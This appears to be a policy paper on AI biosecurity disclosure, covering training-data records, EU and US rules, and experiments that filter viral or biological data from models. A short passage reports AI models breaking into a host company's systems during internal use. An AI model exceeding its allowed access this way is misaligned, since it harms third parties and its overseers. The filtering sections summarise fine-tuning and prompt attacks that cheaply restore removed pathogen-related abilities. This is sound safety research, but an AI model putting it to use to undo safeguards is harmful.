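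Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biology*, surveyed 480 biological models for the Commission's research service. They found that EU law assumes assessment methods that do not exist yet for such models, and that developers of nearly half the models had released neither the weights nor the training code. A law could require these developers to describe their training data now, but a duty to report CBRN test results would mean little until researchers agree on the tests.

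The United States has a similar gap. The FRONTIER Act defines a foundation model as one with broad training data and general output, so it would exclude most specialised biology models, however much compute they used. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves an entity of concern, such as a country of concern. A November policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA places duties on suppliers and customers, but not necessarily on developers of design software.

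The distinction between the two kinds of model is also becoming less clear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry paper, describes general-purpose agents that may increasingly coordinate several biological tools in one workflow. A frontier developer's test result could then depend on a specialised model that no disclosure law covers. At a minimum, the developer should have to state which biological tools the model could use during the test.

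### Models used only inside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that Google and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents during testing, and that legal experts were questioning how far the EU's powers extend. These incidents show that a model can cause harm before its developer releases it, although they involved hacking, not biology.

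Under the Commission's guidelines, a company places a model on the EU market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to providing others with a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. So the Act probably covers a model that runs a company's customer accounts, but may not cover one that only helps to design the next model.

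The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The fuller report on each model would be due only when the developer deploys it, which means making it available to a third party. A smaller frontier developer that kept a dangerous model in-house would therefore have no routine duty to tell anyone about it.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information about internal deployments developers should disclose. Its own list includes whether internally deployed models generate training data. This matters for provenance because a released model may have been trained on data from an unreleased one that no outsider has tested. The main drawback is commercial, since a report could reveal a new training run to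 competitors well before release. The paper would limit public disclosure to summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted third parties.

### Openly released weights

A developer can withdraw an online service or add a filter to it, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. The FRONTIER Act treats a release of weights as a possible substantial modification, which would require a new report. But the report may appear on the same day as the weights, when it is too late for officials to prevent the release. A drafter should require the report some weeks before open weights are released.

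The EU exempts some open-source models from the technical file because publishing the weights and other information already provides transparency. Models with systemic risk do not qualify, nor do models whose licences limit them to non-commercial or research use. Even exempt models need a public summary of their training data because, as the Commission notes, an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the data. The same reasoning supports keeping biosecurity data records for open models.

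Restricting the disclosure duty to open models would also be a mistake. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, warns that limited access to biological models may prevent some misuse but also make it harder to see what the models can do.

### Fine-tuned and special-access versions

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. The Commission normally treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. A company that counts as a provider under this test needs to document only the modification, including any new training data.

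This rule works poorly for dangerous biology. If a company fine-tuned an open model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the duty would apply only if the fine-tuning used more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning on a small set of virology data might take less than a ten-thousandth of that. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the test. A drafter could add a second trigger for any modification that uses sensitive pathogen data or removes CBRN safeguards.

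The FRONTIER Act counts compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning that "the developer" applies. It is unclear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must add the original run to its own total. If it must, a small firm could become a frontier developer after a few hours of fine-tuning, but if it doesn't have to, the Act would not cover most modified versions.

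Developers also make special versions themselves, such as models with fewer restrictions for approved scientists. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the policy institute GovAI, found that biological evaluations have focused on the standard product and covered these trusted-access programmes less consistently. A disclosure duty should therefore apply to each version that differs in its safeguards or relevant training data, even when the versions share a product name.

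### Foreign developers

The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and a provider from outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU from distribution, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes responsible instead. The FRONTIER Act would cover entities operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which is broad as written.

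Neither approach helps much when a foreign developer posts weights online and has no staff, assets or customers in the jurisdiction. The EU does not treat a site that hosts the weights as the model's provider. A regulator could put the duty on local companies that offer the model commercially, but they may know nothing about its training data. The law would have to let them report that the information is missing. Officials could then decide whether to test the model themselves or restrict its commercial use.

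### When the duty should apply

A notice before training gives officials their only chance to influence what goes into the model. If they object to a dataset afterwards, the developer has to retrain the model or try to suppress what it has learned. EU providers must already notify the Commission within two weeks of when they can reasonably foresee that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, which may be before training begins. That notice covers compute and how the provider estimated it, but it could also list the planned filters and any sensitive biological data. A notice sent before training cannot include test results, and some of the plans in it will change.

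Requiring reports before internal use would cover the period when employees have a powerful model that the public has not heard of. The developer can already test the model at this stage. But developers produce many internal versions, and reporting on each one would slow research for little benefit. The duty could start when a developer first makes a model widely available to staff or uses it to generate training data.

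A report at release is most useful to the public, but it comes late for everyone else, especially if the model's weights are open.

Requiring updates after a substantial modification keeps the record current, but its effect depends on how the law defines that term. The FRONTIER Act's definition refers to a significant change in how a developer *deploys* a model, such as adding a feature or allowing customers to fine-tune it. A developer that trained the model further on biology papers but changed nothing else could argue that no new report was due. Drafters should explicitly include changes to training data and safeguards in the definition.

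Reports at fixed intervals catch gradual changes made through updates too small to trigger a report on their own. Besides the FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries on internal use, independent verifiers would report on the largest developers at least every six months. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing benchmark scores for internal models at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. However, if reports are due only at fixed intervals, a model can change the day after a report, and officials receive many nearly identical documents.

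A workable rule would require developers to file a short notice before training, a full record before wide internal use or release, and an update whenever the data, safeguards or access change. An annual confirmation would be enough for unchanged models.

### The burden on small developers and academic biology

Universities and small companies build many biological models, and few have compliance staff. If a duty covered every model trained on biological data, a group studying crop diseases might spend weeks on documents that no official would read. The Commission has already responded to a similar concern about general-purpose models. Its draft threshold was 10²² operations, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's note on the consultation. The final guidelines raised it to 10²³, partly because academic and other non-commercial researchers had built several models below that level.

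Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the EU's strictest requirements, and that the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. This answers part of the objection, but an exemption based on purpose would still leave out a university model trained on dangerous data, even if the university later let anyone download it.

It would be better to base coverage on the sensitivity of the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends identifying the few types of biological data most open to misuse, restricting those narrowly and leaving the vast majority easy to obtain. Producing the sensitive data takes money and expertise, so there should be fewer sources to supervise than people who can train a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how Biosecurity Data Levels, a proposed ranking of pathogen data, could determine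 how strict the controls are. China's AI safety framework also uses criteria other than size. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that the framework rates pathogen-design applications as "major" or "especially major" risks on its five-tier scale.

Data sensitivity cannot be the only test for deciding which models to cover. General-purpose models use so much training text that most will have been trained on some sensitive biology, and a model may gain dangerous abilities from items that each look harmless on their own. Someone also has to write the list of sensitive data, keep it current and avoid turning it into a guide for attackers.

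A law could therefore use two triggers. General-purpose models above a compute threshold would need both a training-data record and a CBRN evaluation record, whatever data they were trained on. A specialised model of any size would need a data record if its developer trained it on listed pathogen data, and would also need CBRN tests once suitable methods exist. The 15-person company in the example would have to file a record, while the crop-disease group would have to file only if it used listed data.

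## Which training data affect CBRN capability

A list of sensitive data is useful only if a model's dangerous abilities depend on the listed data. Researchers test this by removing one category of data, training a model on the rest and comparing it with a similar model trained on all the data. In biology, these experiments have found a clear link between training data and these abilities, both in language models and in models of proteins and DNA. But users can often restore some of the missing ability by training the model further or giving it the missing documents.

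### Filtering biology out of a language model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens apiece. One model was trained on all the data. The others were trained after removing "dual-use" biology, meaning material with both beneficial and harmful applications.

The full filter had two stages. First, software searched each document for terms that another AI model had extracted from papers on sensitive biology. About 92% of pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms, so the team kept them. A small classifier then judged the rest, so that the team could keep papers that only shared some vocabulary with the dangerous ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the search caught, which was 8.4% of pretraining documents. Even with the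 classifier, filtering needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The team measured the effect with a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, where the model had to rate each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on tests of general knowledge did not noticeably drop.

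The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of sensitive biology text. They reported substantial resistance for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred. The longest attack stopped at 10,000 steps, so the experiment does not show how much more fine-tuning the models could withstand.

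This resistance is large compared with that of other safeguards but small in absolute terms. The fine-tuning text amounted to less than 0.06% of the original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect obtaining good data to be harder than running more steps. The fairly harmless public dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make.

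A developer could also filter its pretraining data carefully and then restore the capability with a small, well-chosen dataset in post-training. A disclosure duty limited to pretraining data, or to datasets above a certain size, would not cover that dataset.

These models were far weaker than frontier models, and multiple-choice questions do not measure laboratory skill. Several frontier developers had said that they filtered harmful content from pretraining data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether these developers' filters resemble the one in the experiment.

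### How the effect changes with model size

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how the effect of filtering training data changes as models grow. Their models, which ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medicine as a substitute. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related field.

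Researchers compared two methods of filtering medical content from training data. Document filtering discards a whole text if a classifier judges it to be medical. Token filtering keeps the text but stops the model from learning the medical words and phrases in it. To predict medical text as well as their largest document-filtered model, an unfiltered model would need about one-thirtieth of that model's compute. To match their largest token-filtered model, it would need about one seven-thousandth. Models trained with either method scored around chance on two sets of medical examination questions. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology.

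The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, which is encouraging for filtering frontier models. The results also show that a bare statement about filtering conveys little, because two developers could both truthfully report that they had "removed medical content" even if one method had held back learning more than 200 times as much as the other.

When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the data, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text, but the model then lost some of its other knowledge. Models can also learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

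They also warn that the trend with size could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter missed, or from material it found with a search tool. Their largest model was much smaller than a frontier model, so this remains a serious possibility.

Another difficulty is that a classifier detects text *about* a subject, which may not be the text that most improves a model's ability in it. A passage on statistics could help a model interpret medical trials without containing any medical terms. Training-data attribution, which estimates how much particular data contributed to an ability, might eventually help find such passages.

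Rathi and Radford suggest that developers could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. Developers could create the second by training the first on the missing material instead of starting from scratch. The two versions would then share nearly all of their training history but differ in the capabilities that concern a biosecurity official.

### Withheld viral data in ESM3 and Evo 2

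Some developers of specialised biological models have already released models trained on filtered data. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, which describes the downloadable version of ESM3, states that the company removed data related to viruses, along with "some proteins" found in organisms on a United States government list of dangerous agents. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* reports that removing viral proteins noticeably reduced the model's performance on virus-related tests.

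*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that Evo 2, an openly available model of DNA, was trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. When users asked the model for sequences from viruses that infect humans, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a paper on governing such models, concludes that a dataset's composition shapes what a model can do.

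A model that fails to produce something when asked may still hold relevant information. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson) reports tests of Evo 2's internal activity as well as its output. Signals in that activity helped predict properties of viruses, and in one comparison they worked about as well as signals from an unfiltered protein model. The predictions were still poor. Their correlation with laboratory results was only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match, and Wei and colleagues consider them too unreliable for easy misuse.

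In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training could restore the ability that the filter had removed. They trained one copy of Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans and another on viruses that infect only bacteria. They asked both to predict a medically important property of a virus that neither had seen. The first copy scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the second did no better than chance. Since both copies had extra training, this suggests that the type of data made the difference. The restored ability was still modest, as a specialised tool scored 0.8.

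The team withheld its code and some details of its method because they could be information hazards. It tested the model's predictions but not its ability to generate new sequences. The team also had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it could not measure how much of the lost ability had returned.

### The 2026 study of protein models

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, made that comparison possible by training both filtered and unfiltered models. They used the design of ESM-2, a predecessor of ESM3, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The narrowest of their four filters removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the dataset's entries, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8%.

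Filtering out viral data made the models worse at predicting viral protein sequences and had almost no effect on their performance with other proteins. The gap on viral proteins grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. It was especially clear when the models predicted how mutations change a protein. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins (uncertainty range 13% to 60%), compared with 99% as much on other proteins.

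In models with 650 million parameters, the narrow filter had more than 60% of the broad filter's effect on predicting viral sequences, while removing about 1/42 as many entries. This supports keeping a list of sensitive data short, because most of the benefit may come from a small part of the data.

An average can hide which viruses filtering affected. At the largest size, one virus family accounted for about 78% of the loss in ability to predict viral sequences. Most of the effect fell on viruses that infect humans but are not among the pathogens of greatest concern. A developer could therefore accurately report that filtering had weakened its model's average performance on viruses, even if performance on the most dangerous ones had hardly changed.

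Maiwald and colleagues also found that further training on the missing viral data restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took $47 to $79 of computing time and, by the usual rule of thumb, less than 0.5% of the original training compute. They estimate that one of the fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would have cost about $50, assuming the attacker already had suitable text. Assuming that an attacker already has the data is reasonable for proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public.

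Findings differ on whether larger models are harder to restore. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a greater share of their original training data to recover, while Rathi and Radford, who studied a different kind of model, found that larger models needed a smaller share. Rathi and Radford also gave their larger models more training data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues kept the amount the same, which may explain part of the difference.

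The protein study is limited because the team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and measured prediction rather than the ability to cause harm. Its results still give some support to controlling data at the source. When the team removed some viral families but not others, performance fell mainly on the removed families. The models evidently relied on data from each family and could not easily make up for its absence with data from the others.

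### When a model can do without the data

A user can supply information that was filtered out of a model's training data by including it in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and included the relevant summary with some of them. The filtered models answered those questions well. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, made them worse at using the summaries. But none of the defences tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with documents in the prompt.

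O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a document with a search tool could read it without the model's help, so the extra danger may be limited. This argument is weaker when the useful facts are spread over hundreds of papers, since a model can read them all and pick out what matters. A developer that filters its training data and then connects the model to a search engine or a scientific database should therefore disclose both.

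Models can also recover some ability from harmless scientific data. Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. This closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. The same training also helped the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind. Still, a list of sensitive datasets cannot include everything that contributes to a dangerous ability.

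O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best against precise knowledge found in only a small part of the training data. It seems to work less well against general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abusive text, which a model can learn from almost any part of the data. By the same reasoning, filtering should work poorly against skills that rest on broad, widely taught knowledge.

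In a comparable case from cybersecurity, Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test only modestly. A likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot would not have wanted to remove. The filter may also have missed much of the material, and the score is not enough to tell which explanation is right. If Moonshot had disclosed only the removal, readers could easily have assumed that the model had little hacking ability.

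### Chemical, radiological and nuclear knowledge

The experiments described so far concern biology and medicine, apart from the Kimi comparison. Rathi and Radford cite 2025 work at Anthropic by Chen and colleagues as evidence that filtering can suppress CBRN-related abilities more generally. This suggests that filtering would have some effect in other fields, but the size of the effect probably depends on how the knowledge is distributed.

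Chemistry, like hacking, may be harder to filter out of training data than knowledge of a single viral family. Much of the knowledge relevant to chemical weapons also appears in industrial, agricultural and medical texts, and a model that is good at chemistry may be able to infer part of what a filter removed. A filter broad enough to prevent this could make the model less useful to ordinary chemists.

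Classified knowledge of nuclear weapons design should already be missing from public training data. Filtering out public nuclear information could therefore lower a model's score on a test of public facts without greatly changing the real risk. The data of most concern would come from a government laboratory, a contractor or a leak, so a regulator would learn more by asking where the technical nuclear material came from than by asking which topics the developer filtered.

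Training data probably matter least for radiological weapons, where the main obstacle is obtaining radioactive material, although a model could still help with planning.

A disclosure duty could reflect these differences by requiring the most detail about biological data. For chemical, radiological and nuclear data, it could require developers to state whether they filtered the data, how filtering affected test results, and whether any technical material came from non-public sources.

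### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

The Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) framework is the most developed proposal for deciding which biological data are sensitive. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, by Doni Bloomfield, Jassi Pannu and colleagues, proposes ranking data by how much they could be expected to add to a model's dangerous abilities. These levels are unrelated to the similarly named biosafety levels for laboratories, so work in a level 3 laboratory does not necessarily produce level 3 data.

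| Level | Kind of data | Proposed access | Main security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which could teach a model their general patterns | Managed access | Logs of who used the data and why, limits on bulk downloads, alerts for unusual activity |
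| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics infect different species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users must prove their identity and credentials | As above, plus physical security keys and hidden markers that help trace leaks |
| BDL-3 | Data linking viruses from families likely to infect humans to how they spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval for each use | As above, plus secure research environments |
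| BDL-4 | Data on variants from families with human pandemic potential that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Screening in advance | As above, with the strictest checks on users and a record of where the data go |

A secure research environment is a computing facility where approved scientists analyse data without taking a copy away. Staff check results before releasing them, and could refuse to release a model trained on the most hazardous data. Health researchers already use such facilities for patient records, though rarely for training large AI models.

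The framework assumes that models learn abilities closely related to the information in their data. It therefore ranks laboratory measurements of what a virus does above its genetic sequence alone, because behaviour is difficult to predict from sequence. The researchers acknowledge that some models already predict how well viruses survive and reproduce using only sequences. In the protein study, the unfiltered models also learned to predict the effects of mutations from sequences alone. If larger models do this well, level 1 data may deserve stricter treatment.

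All the data types listed in levels 1 to 4 concern viruses, so the framework, read literally, puts data on bacteria and toxins in level 0, along with written laboratory protocols. That may suit a framework for specialised biological models, but a language model could learn a lot from text that explains why experiments fail. A legislature that adopted the levels for frontier developers would need to add categories for such material.

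The proposed controls also apply only to newly created data, because existing public datasets are already widely copied. A disclosure duty does not need this limit, since requiring a developer to report training on an existing dataset does not restrict anyone's access to it. The protein study also shows that existing data can restore an ability that filtering had removed.

### Outbreaks, appeals and revision

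Restricted data may be most valuable during an outbreak, when scientists need to share information about a new virus quickly. Black and colleagues note that limiting what models can do with viruses may also hold back vaccine design. Controls that delayed this work by a few weeks could cause more deaths than they prevented.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* responds by recommending that policymakers lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant, continuing outbreak. This answers much of the objection, but data are often most useful before anyone has officially recognised an outbreak, and officials cannot recall them once it ends. A model trained during the exemption will also keep what it learned. Developers should therefore record the level that applied to a dataset when they used it, and any exemption, so that a regulator can later identify models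 trained under one.

Researchers would also need protection from slow or arbitrary decisions. Committees that control access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to answer a request, and scientists have little chance to appeal. Under the BDL proposal, scientists would classify their own data before collecting them, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover private companies as well as scientists with government grants.

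An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the detailed rules and revise them regularly. It would have to specify which viral families, types of data and quantities belong in each level, because the present descriptions are too general to apply consistently. The proposal describes these descriptions as preliminary and recommends more experiments on which data produce dangerous abilities. Developers' own records could supply some of this evidence if they showed how test results changed when particular data were added or removed.

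The BDL framework regulates the people who create and hold data, but it would not by itself require AI developers to tell a regulator what they had trained on. Legislators should check for the same gap in the biological data bills that OpenAI endorsed in September 2026, because a law can fund, standardise or restrict datasets without requiring developers to report which ones they used. A short clause could require anyone who trains a model on data at or above a given level to notify the regulator.

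## What a training-data record should contain

Developers already publish two legally required disclosures about their training data, a public summary for the European Union and a web page for California under AB 2013. A developer can complete either one truthfully without revealing the data that matter most for CBRN capability.

### The EU template, field by field

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes a six-page form that developers must use to summarize their training data. The summary covers all training data, from pretraining to post-training, and must be public by the time the model reaches the EU market. Many of the form's fields concern "modalities", meaning kinds of content such as text, images, audio and video.

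| Field | What the developer states | Would it reveal a CBRN-relevant source? |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Version names, release date, and any general-purpose model it was built from | Indirectly, by pointing to an earlier model whose data also matter |
| Size and type of content | One of three broad size ranges for each modality, with a general description | No. "Scientific text" could mean astronomy or virology |
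| Dates and languages | Latest collection date, languages and other broad characteristics | Rarely, though the date can rule out newer datasets |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset, and a general description of the rest | Only if the dataset is very large |
| Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and their modality | No. An archive of virology journals would appear as "text" |
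| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Only if the public already knows of the dataset |
| Scraped websites | Crawler names, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domain names | Only if the site supplied enough content |
| User data | Whether the developer used any, from which services, and the modality | No. The developer need not give topics |
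| Synthetic data | Names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market, and information about any others | Often, for released models |
| Other sources | A narrative description, including data that people wrote or labelled for the developer | Only if the developer mentions the field of expertise |
| Processing | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | No. Most dangerous biology is legal to publish |

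The threshold for naming a public dataset is too high to catch specialised material. A dataset is "large" only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that modality used in training. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, 3% is 300 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens of biology text, about a thousandth of that amount, when they tried to restore dangerous knowledge to their filtered models.

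What a developer must disclose may depend on how it classifies biological sequences. If it lists them as a separate modality, it must name any public dataset that exceeds 3% of the public sequence data, which could include a collection of viral genomes. If it counts sequences as text, it does not have to name the same collection. The template does not specify which classification is right.

Licensed data receive the least detail because, as the European Commission explains, the rightsholders are parties to the contracts. That is a sensible reason in copyright law, but it does not help a biosecurity official, who has not seen the contracts.

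The field on illegal content also expressly excludes "data selection practices", so a developer need not use it to describe a filter for lawful virology papers. The mandatory fields cover material that a model looks up while answering a question only if the model learns from it, so a developer need not mention a virology database that the model only consults.

### California's twelve items

AB 2013 has a shorter list, which AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces in full in *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024). The first item, the sources or owners of the datasets, is the most useful. It has no size threshold and no exception for licensed data, so on a literal reading it would reveal a small virology dataset or the company that owned it. However, the law asks for this information only as part of a "high-level summary", and Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's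 AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that it does not specify how detailed the summary must be.

Developers must also describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose and what types of data points they contain, and either description could reveal a dataset's subject. A company that bought laboratory measurements to make its model better at biology would have to give some reason for using them. For unlabeled data, though, describing the "general characteristics" is enough. Developers may give the number of data points as a broad range.

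Four items concern legal status: whether the data include intellectual property, personal information, or aggregate consumer information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. None would identify a CBRN-relevant source, but if a developer disclosed that it had bought data, an investigator would at least know to ask for the contracts.

The item on cleaning does not cover how well a filter worked. Developers must also give the period in which the data were collected and the date they first used each dataset. The date of first use would help an investigator who already knew of a dataset work out which model versions could have learned from it, though neither item would identify a dangerous source. The EU template has no field for the date of first use.

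The last item is whether the developer used synthetic data generation, but the developer need not name the model that produced the data. The law defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with similar statistical characteristics, which may not cover training a student model on a teacher model's answers.

Under AB 2013, training a system "includes testing, validating, or fine tuning", so the question sets in a developer's own biology evaluations arguably belong in the summary too. A safety law could copy this wording, because a record of which test questions a developer held, and when, would help show whether the model had seen them in training.

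### The dispute over the top 10 percent of domains

The most disputed field in the EU template covers scraped websites. Developers must list the domain names that make up the top 10% by the amount of content taken from them. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. The European Federation of Journalists joined other media and creative groups in criticising the template, partly because it leaves the other 90% of scraped domains undisclosed. The Commission defends the list as a balance between useful disclosure and the protection of trade secrets.

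The rule is also unclear. Two weeks after the rule's publication, *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported uncertainty about whether developers should rank domains separately for each modality or all together, and about how to measure size. Ranking all domains together by file size would let video sites crowd out text sites, including those that host scientific papers, because an hour of video takes up far more space than a paper. The template calls for a ranking that is "representative" across modalities but gives no method.

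The form of the answer is open to argument. The explanatory notice refers to a summary list in "summarised narrative form", but the template requires a list of names, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* also describes a list. The template and the FAQ are the better guide because a description of website types already has its own field.

A developer can follow the rule and still leave a small specialised source off the list. Suppose a developer scrapes 5 million domains and lists the top 500,000. A laboratory's website with 50 detailed protocols might supply 200,000 tokens. It would appear only if fewer than 500,000 other sites supplied more, and shops, forums and local newspapers could easily fill those places. The list might also name a repository of several million papers without showing whether the developer kept or removed the virology papers.

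A developer can also avoid listing domain names by taking its web text from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. The template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, so the developer gives only a name and a link. Outsiders could look up the domains if they knew which edition the developer had used, but most developers do not say.

Lengthening the list to 20% or 50% would help publishers more than it would help a safety regulator. For CBRN purposes, developers should rank domains by how much sensitive material their filters flagged, and give the regulator the highest-ranked domains. The laboratory's website might then appear near the top.

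### What developers have published

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) conducted the first systematic review of EU summaries, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, with funding from Mozilla. They searched for summaries in January 2026, found little to examine, and assessed five documents. They scored each against up to 242 criteria, then gave it one grade for transparency and another for usefulness.

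| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3-3B, Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct, SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | D | F |

Microsoft had not labelled the Phi-4 document as its EU summary, but the researchers assessed it because its structure was so similar to one. Whole sections were missing. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

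The grades measure how well a developer completed the form, not how much a safety regulator would learn from it. Bria AI earned an A for usefulness partly because it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little information. A developer that licensed a large virology archive and ticked the same boxes could earn the same grade.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026) found no training-data summaries from the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. The duty to publish them had applied to new models since August 2025, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it.

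That changed as enforcement approached. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 23 July, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the AI Office gained its powers. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries by 7 August and judged that another 20 models lacked one. No developer had named the specific websites it scraped. Some summaries were hard to find, and Google had used one document for a whole family of models despite significant differences in their training.

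The count has since doubled to 80 summaries by December 2026, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker, with 46 models apparently still missing one. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI have all published some. Their grades are mostly around C for transparency and between C and D+ for usefulness. Small open developers still have the best grades. The tracker also cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

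OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows what a regulator would learn from a current disclosure. It names only one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and does not specify the edition. Where the template requires domain names, it gives categories such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories". It describes private datasets as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". Most of the content was "filtered for quality and safety", but the summary does not list the topics OpenAI removed.

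The synthetic data entry is better because it names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources, so an official would know which earlier models to examine. It also mentions "specialized internal and third-party models", without naming them, that were used partly where training data are scarce. Dangerous biology is one such area, but an official can't tell from the summary whether OpenAI used these models for it.

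The California disclosures are no more detailed. OpenAI and Anthropic had posted theirs by January 2026, and Sokhansanj describes both as general, especially OpenAI's. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) also reported descriptions far too broad to identify individual datasets. The Attorney General had issued no guidance by then, so the companies had little reason to write more.

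### A record for a safety regulator

A safety regulator needs a data manifest, an itemised list of the datasets used in a training run. McKernon and colleagues propose a registry that would include the amount, type and provenance of training data. It would rely mostly on information developers already have, which keeps the burden low. "Provenance" still needs to be broken down into specific fields. Blankvoort and colleagues found that the narrative answers in the EU form made summaries hard to compare, and they recommend more structured questions.

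An entry for a sensitive dataset might look like this invented one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset and version | Laboratory measurements of animal viruses, version 3.2 |
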